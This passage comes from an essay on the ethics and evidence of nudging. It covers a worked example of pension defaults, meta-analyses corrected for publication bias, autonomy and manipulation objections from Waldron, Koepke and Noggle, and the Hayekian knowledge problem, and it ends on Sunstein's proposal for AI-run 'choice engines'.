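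| | Default with opt-out | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the 400 inert workers | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost to the 100 with good reason to stay out | −$500 | −$300,000 |
| Administration | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **$197,500** | **−$102,000** |

In the formula, *p* is 0.4 and *B* is $500 under both policies. Averaged over the 600 workers who would choose well, *C* is about 83 cents under the default and $500 under the mandate.

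The calculation assumes that all 100 workers with good reason to opt out will do so. But they may procrastinate too, and each one who never opts out loses $3,000 instead of $5. If 25 of them stay in, the default's net benefit falls to $122,625. If 66 stay in, the default is slightly worse than having no policy, and if all 100 do, it is exactly as bad as the mandate. The formula divides people into those who err and those who choose well, but someone can recognise the right choice and still fail to act on it.

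### How much nudges change behaviour

In 2022, Mertens and three colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, meaning that the nudged and un-nudged groups differed by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would be ahead of about two-thirds of people who were not nudged.

The average is too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and not failures. Mertens and colleagues judged this publication bias to be moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it severe. They reanalysed the data by combining many statistical models. Some of these estimate how often weak results go unpublished, and others check whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they would if such studies were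 published only when they happened to find a large effect.

| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction (*d*) | After correction (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than its result for defaults. For information nudges, the data are about 34 times more probable if the average effect is zero than if it is not. For structural nudges, which include defaults, the data are almost equally probable under either hypothesis, and the plausible range for the average effect is 0 to 0.43. The paper also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

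A larger synthesis by Hu and colleagues (2025) has not settled the matter. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, it combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect size was 0.27. One correction for publication bias barely changed this figure, but a correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects reduced it to 0.004. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging the studies at all, because an average over very different nudges does not describe the effect of any one of them.

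Trials that report every result avoid publication bias. Several governments have "nudge units", teams that test small changes to official letters and forms. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers 126 randomised trials involving more than 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States. The average nudge increased the behaviour it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. An extra 14 people in every 1,000 may be well worth having when a new letter costs almost nothing, but it is a modest result for a programme that was supposed to correct widespread human error.

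DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, which have much larger effects. In the review by Beshears and colleagues, automatic enrolment raises participation in pension plans by at least 26 percentage points. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of how messages about what other people do affect health behaviour, and finds no effect after correction for publication bias. Thaler and Sunstein's case is therefore strongest for defaults, and the success of defaults in pension enrolment is little reason to expect much from such messages.

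### Automatic enrolment and long-run saving

Participation in a pension plan is only a means to having more money in old age. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American pension plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment increased saving strongly after 12 months, but the average increase was modest by 36 months, because workers who had not been enrolled automatically compensated by saving more later. Part of the low saving that looks like a mistake in the first year is therefore only a delay. Automatic enrolment did make savings noticeably less unequal.

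Choukhmane's model fits this behaviour with an opt-out cost of about $250, compared with thousands of dollars in earlier studies. If each of the 100 objectors in the worked example paid $250 instead of $5, the default would still produce a net benefit of $173,000. But Choukhmane concludes that automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or strongly favours redistribution. A policymaker who accepts workers' own preferences may therefore find little to improve, which is awkward for a programme meant to help people by their own standards.

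Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, reached a similar result by following people further through their careers. They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Each policy applied only to new staff, so they could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Methods like those of the early studies gave an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income, but their own estimate was 0.6%.

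The difference has several causes. Workers without automatic enrolment gradually caught up. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who left a firm took out 42% of their pension balances in cash. Many employees also refused the automatic increases, which grew out of Save More Tomorrow. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date it was due, and 29% on the third. Reuter, reviewing the research on automatic enrolment, adds that people financed some of the extra saving by borrowing.

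The study covered only nine firms, and Choi and colleagues caution that a more representative sample might give a different figure. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that Laibson still considers the automatic features "a net positive for our workers", although he said they were not producing long-run wealth. In the worked example, if the $500 gain shrank to about $115, in proportion to Choi and colleagues' estimate, the default would still come out $43,500 ahead, provided that everyone with good reason to leave did so.

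People often use the freedom that the nudge leaves them to undo its effect. The bias towards the present that keeps workers in the savings plan also leads them to spend the money when they change jobs. Choi and colleagues point to a related model in which, if people differ enough in the strength of that bias, the best savings system locks up a large share of their wealth until retirement and doesn't let them opt out.

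### Three camps

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) divides the debate's participants into coercive paternalists, libertarian paternalists and antipaternalists. All three accept that people at least sometimes depart from perfect rationality, but they disagree about what follows from it.

Coercive paternalists think nudges don't go far enough. Sunstein places Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes in this camp along with Conly, and apparently Nick Chater and George Loewenstein too. Loewenstein was one of the economists who proposed asymmetric paternalism in 2003.

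Antipaternalists such as Ralph Hertwig, Riccardo Rebonato and Mario Rizzo doubt that outsiders can tell a mistake from an unusual preference. Someone who eats a lot of brownies may just like them. These critics also point out that officials make errors, serve powerful interests and know little about individual lives. Many of them prefer "boosts", which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A school might teach statistics or personal finance so that workers can judge a pension plan.

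Sunstein thinks each camp is right under some conditions, if the test is human welfare. When people differ a lot in what suits them, nudges often do better than mandates because people can opt out of a nudge that doesn't suit them. The case for coercion is stronger when all or most people make the same mistake. If people differ but are well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone.

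The worked example illustrates the first two conditions. The mandate fails there only because 100 workers have good reason to stay out. If there were no such workers, and the default permanently helped just 100 of the 400 inert ones, the default would be worth $48,000 and the mandate $198,000. The choice between nudging and coercion therefore depends on how many people the rule would not suit and how well the nudge works. Evidence since 2003 suggests that nudges work less well than they once appeared to.

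Sunstein also suggests that people should have a say in whether they choose at all. Someone bored by pensions may prefer to leave the decision to their employer, and he argues that respecting this preference is not paternalistic. But a default applies equally to workers who would rather decide for themselves, and an employer that enrols everyone without asking cannot tell the two groups apart.

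## Whether freedom to opt out is enough for autonomy

Thaler and Sunstein would tell workers who want to decide for themselves that they can always leave the plan. Koepke notes in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Authority Of The Autonomous Person* (2013) that they think this freedom adequately accounts for autonomy, because the planner blocks no option and attaches no heavy penalty to any. Several philosophers reply that someone can have every option open and still not be in charge of their own choice.

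### Control over deliberation

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, the range of alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. They accept that a default leaves freedom almost untouched (2010, quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). But a default pushes people towards one option by means other than persuasion, so what people do partly reflects the planner's tactics and not just their own view of the alternatives.

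Hausman and Welch compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan where there was none before. This may greatly help staff who would never have saved on their own, but mainly by adding an option. The other designs a plan around its staff's known weaknesses so that they will contribute more. Hausman and Welch consider only the second plan paternalistic.

Hausman and Welch also suspect that steering can be worse than force. Suppose subliminal messages worked, and the government made television stations flash "Brush your teeth!" during evening programmes. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least decided to do so, but a viewer who brushes because of the message has not. They conclude that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015).

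Few nudges resemble the toothbrush message, and Hausman and Welch accept that where some influence is unavoidable, it must be permissible. A student in a cafeteria queue responds to the position of the dishes whether or not anyone planned it, so her choice is arguably no less her own when somebody planned it. They also accept that cooling-off periods and requirements to choose can help people choose rationally, since these measures counteract bad decision-making without favouring any option. But they still distinguish deliberate influence from accidental influence, because a planner who calculates how to shape a choice imposes one person's will on another.

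Some nudges strengthen deliberation. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) distinguishes nudges that act on automatic thinking, such as defaults, from those that direct people's attention when they reflect, such as a label showing what a fridge costs to run. In an essay summarised in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein argues that nudges can also serve autonomy by leaving people more time for what matters most to them. A worker who accepts the pension default has an evening free to think about changing careers, and may govern their life as a whole better by leaving the pension decision to someone else.

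The objection still applies to any nudge that would worsen people's deliberation, such as the toothbrush message. Automatic enrolment generally does not. Under the old sign-up form, many workers stayed out of the plan through inertia rather than choice, so an employer who changes the default takes little control away from them.

### Which nudges are manipulative?

Manipulation is a more serious charge than bypassing deliberation. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is invalid if somebody manipulated the patient into giving it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports far less agreement about which influences count as manipulative, especially in the debate about nudges.

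In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Honest argument and threats can do that too, so he adds that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which manipulators try to make someone believe, want or feel something that is a mistake by the manipulators' own standards. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he applies this idea to nudges that make a fact stand out. Such a nudge is manipulative if it makes the fact more prominent than its importance to the decision warrants, but not if it draws attention to something that really matters.

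This test gives different answers for different nudges:

- A reminder that pension enrolment closes on Friday is not manipulative. The deadline is real and important, and busy people forget it.
- A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may or may not be. If smokers know the statistics but have never taken them in, the picture can bring their fear into line with the danger. If it presents a rare disease as the usual result of smoking, it makes them more afraid than the facts warrant.
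- A default is usually not manipulative. An employer who sincerely thinks that the plan suits most staff misleads nobody who takes the default as advice. Where the default works through inertia, the employer exploits a failing but does not create one. It would be different if the employer passed off a plan chosen for its high fees as an expert recommendation.
- A hidden framing effect often is. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives an example in The New York Review of Books. Of sixty-year-old men who have smoked a pack a day for forty years, 15 to 20% will die of lung cancer. Waldron says that regulators do not publicise this figure, because some smokers would take comfort in the other 80 to 85%. They say instead that smoking raises the risk, which is true but tells a smoker little without a baseline.

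The regulators in Waldron's example want smokers to do what a well-informed person would do. On Noggle's account, the regulators are still manipulating smokers, because they expect them to give an uninformative statement more weight than it deserves. Waldron does not accuse Sunstein of recommending this.

Defenders of nudging can therefore reply that only some nudges are manipulative. Sunstein takes this view. He says nudges are generally transparent but accepts that a well-meant, manipulative one can undermine autonomy and dignity, especially if people have not consented to it. That concession means freedom to opt out is not enough to protect autonomy. The smoker who reads the slanted statistic remains free to smoke, just as a swindler's victim remains free to keep their money, but this freedom does not excuse the trick in either case.

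### Waldron's dignity objection

Waldron objects to nudges mainly as an affront to dignity, by which he means people's sense of their own worth as choosers. With automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, he goes on ignoring his retirement rather than learning to think about it, and someone else has arranged for this to turn out well. He compares this to indulging a child. The planner acts for his good but treats his choosing as a mere means to it.

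Waldron is also reminded of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a colonial elite gives the natives simple moral rules while privately knowing when it is right to break them. He thinks it is similarly insulting to divide people into experts who understand how people choose and ordinary people whose choices the experts arrange. In his view, Sunstein misses this insult by treating autonomy as a stand-in for welfare or as one more thing that people happen to like. Waldron calls autonomy "a principle about how one's preferences are pursued".

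Sunstein's best reply is to ask what is insulting about automatic enrolment if people are free to leave. Waldron admits that the question is reasonable and agrees that such measures look sensible when taken one at a time. He would prefer planners to make him a better chooser, but his own review describes employees who leave retirement seminars full of enthusiasm and then do nothing, and who may end up with no pension without a nudge.

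The philosopher Joseph Heath, replying in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, considers Waldron's view a precise statement of the outlook we need to abandon. Heath's book *Enlightenment 2.0* argues that people reason well only with a lot of help from their surroundings. Someone who puts the biscuits on a high shelf, or the alarm clock across the room, is exploiting their own laziness, and nobody thinks this undignified, so relying on a weakness is not in itself an insult. Waldron's unease must come from another person doing it without being asked.

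### Exits that nobody notices

People cannot opt out if they do not know they have a choice. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges such as rearranging the food in a cafeteria "work best in the dark". If students learn that the new order is meant to improve their diet, it may have less effect. A planner would then have to choose between keeping the nudge effective and telling people about it.

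*Default options in advance directives influence how patients set goals* (2013) describes an experiment in which 132 seriously ill patients filled in forms about their end-of-life care. Some forms had comfort care already ticked, some had life-extending care ticked, and some were blank. Most patients preferred comfort care, but the ticks influenced their answers. A patient who overlooks the tick may sign up for treatment they never decided to have.

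One reply, from De Marco and Douglas in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, is that a nudge need not be transparent to be easy to resist. A diner who wants cake can walk past the fruit without knowing why it comes first. This reply works better for the cafeteria, where the cake is in plain view, than for a form that a patient signs without reading.

Thaler and Sunstein's safeguard is the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend in public. This rules out policies that depend on the public never finding out, but people may still not know about a nudge when they make their choice. For example, a health ministry could defend its use of pre-ticked forms in a report that no patient reads.

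A 2011 House of Lords report considered two stronger requirements. Planners could tell people about a nudge directly, or they could make sure that a perceptive person could spot it. The report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but settled for the weaker of the two, partly out of concern that disclosure would make nudges less effective.

### What happens when planners disclose a default

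Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested that fear in *Warning* with hypothetical end-of-life forms. The participants, Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, gave their wishes on five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The forms had either comfort or prolonging life ticked in advance. Some participants learned about the ticks before answering, while others learned afterwards and then answered again on a blank form. The table shows the average share who chose comfort.

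| | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Warning beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, then a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning reduced the default's effect by about two-fifths. Studies of other choices have found even less evidence that disclosure weakens defaults. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This difference disappeared when they used only studies with a no-nudge group, but they found no evidence that disclosure weakens nudges.

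Of the 117 comparisons, 103 tested defaults and only two came from outside a laboratory or online study, so the result provides little evidence about other nudges in daily life. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment, found that customers bought about as much fruit with or without a message explaining that the aim was to help them eat healthily. The message did not mention that the fruit had been moved.

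Thinking about a default may matter more than being told about it. In *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support*, Banerjee, John and colleagues (2024) asked 24,303 people in the G7 countries about an imaginary COVID-19 booster campaign. Automatic enrolment lowered people's willingness to have the booster by 0.065 points on a six-point scale, and by 0.125 points when they also had to write down what they thought of the policy. But writing about the ordinary system, in which people book their own appointments, lowered willingness by 0.058 points, nearly as much as the additional drop from writing about the default. Writing about automatic enrolment also lowered approval of it by 0.112 points on an eleven-point scale, whereas writing about the ordinary system made no measurable difference to approval. Thinking about a default may therefore turn people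 against it, although the effect here was very small.

The way a planner discloses a default can greatly affect how many people keep it. In *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), people chose how long a survey to take, with the 11-to-13-minute category selected in advance. When the default was not explained, 60.7% kept it. When people were told its purpose and that the law required the explanation, 56.7% kept it. When they were told that the explanation was voluntary, 94.3% did. The voluntary message was also more eye-catching, but in a second experiment with equally prominent messages, the three figures were 44.4%, 52.5% and 71.4%. Earlier work by the same researchers suggests that people think a planner who volunteers an explanation is more sincere. Such openness may win people's trust without giving them more control, and a planner could use it as another nudge.

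These experiments address Bovens's worry about effectiveness, since planners can usually be honest about a default without making it much less effective. But they are less reassuring about autonomy. Loewenstein and colleagues told participants that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had good reason to read the ticks as advice. Yet the ticks still affected the answers participants then gave on a blank form. If knowing about a default were enough to put people back in control, the difference between the two groups should have disappeared.

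People do seem to opt out of a default when they already know what they want. In the same experiment, more than three-quarters of participants chose comfort as their overall goal for care, and the default made no difference to that choice. It affected only the questions about particular treatments, on which many people probably had no settled view.

### Autonomy as authority

Koepke thinks a planner can wrong people even if every option stays open and the planner does not oppose anything they want. In one of Groll's examples, Ernest is in debt and has never thought of asking his friend Sabina for help. Sabina quietly pays off the debt for his own good, without considering what he would want. She has not gone against Ernest's wishes, because he has none about this, but the debt was his business and she ignored his right to decide about it.

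Ernest had no options to choose from, so Koepke adds a case in which the options remain. Casey eats whatever is nearest while writing essays and complains of feeling ill after too many crisps and sweets. Her flatmate Merritt, who does the shopping with her agreement, moves the healthier food to the front of the cupboards without telling her. He still buys the crisps. Koepke thinks Casey would be right to feel annoyed if she found out.

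Koepke calls the underlying idea "autonomy as authority". It relies on what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a judge's order to disregard a piece of evidence gives jurors a reason to ignore it, however informative it is. Koepke holds that in matters that are a competent adult's own business, the adult's will should similarly exclude other people's views about what would be good for that adult.

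Groll's objection to doctors who merely weigh a competent patient's refusal does not apply when a patient lacks the capacity to decide. The doctor may then treat the patient's wishes as one part of the patient's good and weigh them against the rest. Koepke charges that Thaler and Sunstein reason about everyone in a way that is proper only for incapable patients. Thaler and Sunstein value choosing to the extent that people enjoy it or benefit from it, and think it would be "fanatical" to let autonomy always override welfare in the situations they discuss.

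This objection is the deepest, because making it easier to opt out cannot answer it. But much of the force of Koepke's examples comes from secrecy. If Merritt had said, "I've put the fruit at the front, move it if you like", few people would think he had wronged Casey. Something has to be at the front of the cupboard, and she could have overruled him at once. The same is largely true of an employer who writes to new staff before enrolling them.

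The planner's reasons still matter. An employer can choose a default by guessing what most staff would want, or by judging what would be best for them whatever they want. Guessing doesn't consult the staff, but it at least tries to match their wishes. Koepke's objection applies mainly to planners who consider only what is good for people, and Koepke accepts that the policies themselves might be defensible on other grounds.

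### Asking first

The simplest way to respect people's authority is to ask them. Thaler and Sunstein suggest this for some sensitive matters. For example, a student or parent would have to say whether the school may give the student's address to military recruiters. For most purposes they prefer a default, because it leads more people to the option the planner thinks best.

Thaler and Sunstein point out that forcing people to choose has its own paternalistic element, because many would rather not. Their example is diners who ask a waiter to pick a good bottle of wine and would not be pleased if he told them to choose for themselves. In an abstract published by The Living Library, Sunstein adds that forced choice uses up people's limited attention.

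Koepke replies that the diners asked for the waiter's help, whereas nobody asks workers whether they want a default. This is a good answer, and it suggests a form on which workers can choose to join the plan, stay out, or let the employer decide. Such a form suits both people who dislike choosing and people who insist on it. The employer must still set a default for anyone who never returns the form, but that default applies only to people who were asked directly and did not answer.

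For *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) explained nudges to 1,518 British citizens and asked whether they agreed to be nudged. Although 29% refused, the researchers nudged everyone by setting £2 as the default donation to a charity of the participant's choice. Of those who had refused, 66% kept the default, compared with 68% of those who had agreed. After being told they had been nudged, only 7% of the refusers wanted to change their donation. But on scales from 0 to 10, the refusers reported 1.3 points more resentment of the nudge than the others and about 1.6 points less happiness.

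The nudge was meant to benefit charity rather than the donors, so it was not paternalistic. Every participant faced a default, so the experiment cannot show how much the default changed donations. The people who refused the nudge were already less trusting and more right-leaning, although the differences in resentment and happiness remained after the researchers matched similar people in the two groups. Even so, two-thirds of the people who had explicitly refused the nudge stayed with the default, which is a reason not to treat a low opt-out rate as consent.

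### When an exit is real

An exit also tests the planner's claim to be helping people get what they want. Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, imagines supervisors who make sure that people keep to a medical diet. If those people may not leave the scheme, he argues, it does not seem to track their actual preferences. The test works only if people are really able to leave. An exit does not excuse manipulation or settle Koepke's objection, but Thaler and Sunstein's defence needs one that meets at least four conditions:

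- The person knows of it. The planner tells people, at the time of the choice and in words they understand, what will happen if they do nothing and how to prevent it. A notice on a website is not enough for a patient with a form to sign.
- It is cheap. The cost includes time, attention and embarrassment as well as money. A single tick on the form that announces the default is cheap, but a telephone queue or an interview with a manager is not, especially for people who are ill, busy or poor at paperwork.
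- It is lasting. If the employer puts leavers back into the plan every January, they must refuse again each year, and inertia will eventually catch some of them. People who stayed in at first must also be able to leave later, when they have had time to think.
- Nobody punishes people for using it. A worker who leaves the plan may lose the employer's pension contribution, since that is part of what the plan offers. The worker should not also lose a promotion, or end up on a list of staff who cannot manage their money.

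## Who knows what is good for a person

An easy exit protects people from a planner's mistakes only if they notice them. One of the oldest arguments against paternalism is that planners will make many mistakes, because each person knows their own life better than any outsider.

### Mill and Hayek on knowledge

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives two reasons to expect outsiders to do badly at deciding what is good for a person. The first is that other people, apart from close friends and family, have only a trifling interest in how that person's life goes. The second is that even quite ordinary people have far better means than anyone else of knowing their own feelings and circumstances. Officials who interfere must rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even if true, are as likely as not to be misapplied to the individual case.

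Mill's claim covers only feelings and circumstances. A patient knows how much she minds nausea and her doctor knows how often a drug causes it, but neither can tell alone whether the drug is worth taking. Mill would let outsiders offer advice, and even press it on people, as long as the person concerned remains "the final judge". The doctor can then inform the patient, who still makes the decision.

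In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek made a related argument about economic planning. He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. A shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers knows which ship has room this week. Statistics can't convey that knowledge to a central authority, because they lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the person on the spot, who learns from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

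### What a planner would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman turn Hayek's argument against nudges and "sin taxes". A central planner may know an industry's average costs without knowing those of any one factory. Similarly, a behavioural planner may know from experiments that people tend to overvalue the present without knowing whether a particular worker does. Much of the missing knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, list what a planner would need to find out. Applied to a tax on sugary drinks, the list runs as follows:

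- What drinkers truly prefer. The planner needs to know how much they would drink with full information, perfect reasoning and no lack of willpower. Rizzo and Whitman know of no evidence that people always have definite preferences even under those conditions.
- How strong the bias is. If the tax is too high for the bias, people will drink less than they really want to. Economists' estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary enormously.
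- What people already do about it. Someone whose diet allows desserts at weekends may look to an observer like a dieter who keeps lapsing. Friends and family also talk one another out of mistakes.
- How people will compensate. They may drink less sugar and eat more of something else. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks leads to weight loss.
- What happens to self-control in the long run. People who rely on outside control may get less practice at controlling themselves. The evidence offered for this is slight, mainly a study in which two weeks of exercises improved people's self-control.
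- How biases interact. Present bias makes people put too little effort into distant rewards, and overconfidence about those rewards makes them put in more. Curing only the overconfidence could leave them worse off.
- How people differ. In one study, 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, but 37% gave too much weight to the future.

The research on pensions supports part of this list. Workers who had not been automatically enrolled saved more later, an adjustment that a planner can miss. But Rizzo and Whitman ask too much if they require a planner to know all of this before acting. They rightly criticise economists who compare real markets with an ideal planner. Refusing to act until the planner is ideal makes the same mistake in reverse, because whoever designed the old sign-up form also had only partial knowledge. An employer can test a default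 on half of its new staff and compare the results.

A trial shows what people do, though, not whether they are better off. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein suggests reducing the problem by asking what people choose "under epistemically favorable conditions", when they are in a good position to judge. Rizzo and Whitman complain that he keeps asking readers to imagine a planner who has the relevant knowledge, when the difficulty is how anyone would get it. They have a point about most of the list, but more data may not settle the first item, what people truly prefer.

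### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein answer the question of what people truly prefer by saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that they use the phrase in two different senses. Sunstein replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), where he sorted nudges by how clearly people's own judgement supports them.

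Some people know what they want and need help getting it. Luke, who has heart disease, means to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Others struggle with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but can't quit. When the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad he did. Sunstein thinks both nudges clearly meet the standard.

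Thomas's case is harder. He is ill and does not know whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, so he agrees and is content. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what Thomas could lose by having it, he would have refused and been just as content. Sunstein accepts that the doctor can't use the standard to decide which advice to give, because it only rules out options that patients would dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, planners must study people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

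Sugden agrees about Luke and Ted but doubts that many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this sets a very low bar, and that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He prefers to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. Gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one user in 900, which is few if most gamblers have a problem they want help with. But this count may miss some who do, since people with poor self-control may also fail to press the button.

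Sugden and Sunstein disagree more deeply about Thomas. Sugden imagines that shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks, and wishes he had refused. Thomas was content only while he saw the choice as his doctor had presented it. If his judgement changes with the presentation, nobody can use it to decide which presentation he should get. Sugden therefore thinks Thaler and Sunstein need Thomas to have a "latent preference", a stable wish that he would reveal if he made no errors. He thinks psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Sunstein answers that it is often reasonable to suppose people have prior preferences that bias or ignorance keeps them from satisfying.

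Both are right about their own cases. Ted, unlike Thomas, had made up his mind before the government did anything. The standard works best for people who already know what they want, and it helps planners least where they have the most influence, as with the questions about particular treatments on the end-of-life forms.

### Which self should judge?

Ted is also an easy case because he holds the same view before and after the nudge. Suppose another smoker, Ann, knows the risks, enjoys cigarettes and has no wish to stop. The pictures put her off smoking anyway, and a year later she is pleased.

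The nudge made Ann worse off by her earlier judgement but better off by her later one. The later judgement seems wiser, because she now knows what life without cigarettes is like, but it is partly a product of the nudge. If Ann had gone on smoking, she might have been equally pleased that nobody had interfered. Sunstein acknowledges this danger, recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks later approval is highly relevant to whether a nudge has improved someone's life.

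A planner could avoid choosing between the two Anns by asking what she would want if she were fully informed and free from bias. The planner would then have to decide which of her attitudes are biases. In a simple version of economists' model of present bias, suppose that a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure now and takes away 15 units of health later, and that the smoker multiplies the value of everything in the future by 0.6.

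- Today's cigarette is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so the smoker lights it.
- Tomorrow's cigarette, seen from today, is worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, so the smoker resolves not to have it.

When tomorrow comes, the value is 1 again and the resolution fails. Economists usually treat the resolution as the true preference and the factor of 0.6 as the error. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that we cannot tell from an inconsistency which side is mistaken. The smoker could become consistent by keeping the resolution or by no longer making it.

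Ted regards his resolutions to quit as what he really wants. Another smoker with exactly the same numbers in the model might see those resolutions as passing guilt after a visit to the doctor, and the cigarettes as what they really want. A planner who knew every number in the model would still not know which of the two smokers needed help. The planner could ask them, but would then be relying on the smokers' actual judgement, not an idealised one.

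### Berlin and the "real self"

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a political warning about idealised selves in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He distinguished negative liberty, which is the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The second ideal is attractive, but Berlin thought that rulers could turn it into a defence of tyranny in a few steps:

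1. People are not their own masters when passing desires rule them, so each person has a higher, rational self and a lower one.
2. The higher self is the "real" self.
3. Somebody else may know better than the person what this real self wants.
4. Forcing the person to do it therefore carries out their own will, and is not really coercion.

Berlin allowed that it can be right to coerce people for their own good, and that they may be grateful later. He objected to the further claim that, because Ann would agree to a cigarette ban if she were wiser, she has in fact agreed to it and is free when the police take her cigarettes away. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat an imagined person's choice as the real person's.

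Thaler and Sunstein mostly avoid Berlin's last step. They use what an informed person would choose to set a default, and leave the actual person free to refuse it. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, still objects that the freedom he values "reads as positive liberty", with the state working out what is objectively good for citizens. That objection is fairer when applied to mandates than to nudges. But anyone who counts an idealised choice as consent has taken Berlin's last step, however good their evidence about what the person would choose.

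### If an adviser does know more

Hayek admitted that his case for liberty depended largely on human ignorance. "If there were omniscient men", he wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty*, "there would be little case for liberty." FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960) reprints the passage. He thought such omniscience unlikely, because even the wisest person has very little of the knowledge that a whole society uses. Rizzo and Whitman similarly accept, in an abstract published as Agoraphilia's *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), that policymakers with all the relevant information could improve people's lives by those people's own standards.

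A 2017 Econlib post argues that Hayek conceded too much, because a government that knows exactly what people want may still not give it to them. This is Mill's other reason for distrusting outsiders, that they care less about a person's good than the person does, and knowing more would not change that.

Hayek also valued freedom because it lets people discover things nobody yet knows, including new goals. He imagined a society that forbids every experiment that looks wasteful given accepted knowledge. Such a society might learn to avoid all disappointment, then stop advancing because it had no occasion to learn anything else. An adviser who has studied everybody's past choices still doesn't know what they would have discovered by trying something different. That is a reason to leave room for odd choices, though it does little for the person who makes a bad one.

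### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein believes AI can supply much of the knowledge that planners lack. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) and *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025) propose "choice engines", which are tools, often run by AI, that use information about a person to recommend what to choose. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine could list options, rank them as "Good, Better, and Best", or name one as "Best For You".

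His case starts from the fact that people respond differently to the same measure. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average participant in a large study would have paid about $1 not to see them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. A measure can therefore improve average behaviour and still make people worse off overall, by bothering those who didn't need it and shaming those who did. A choice engine could treat each person differently.

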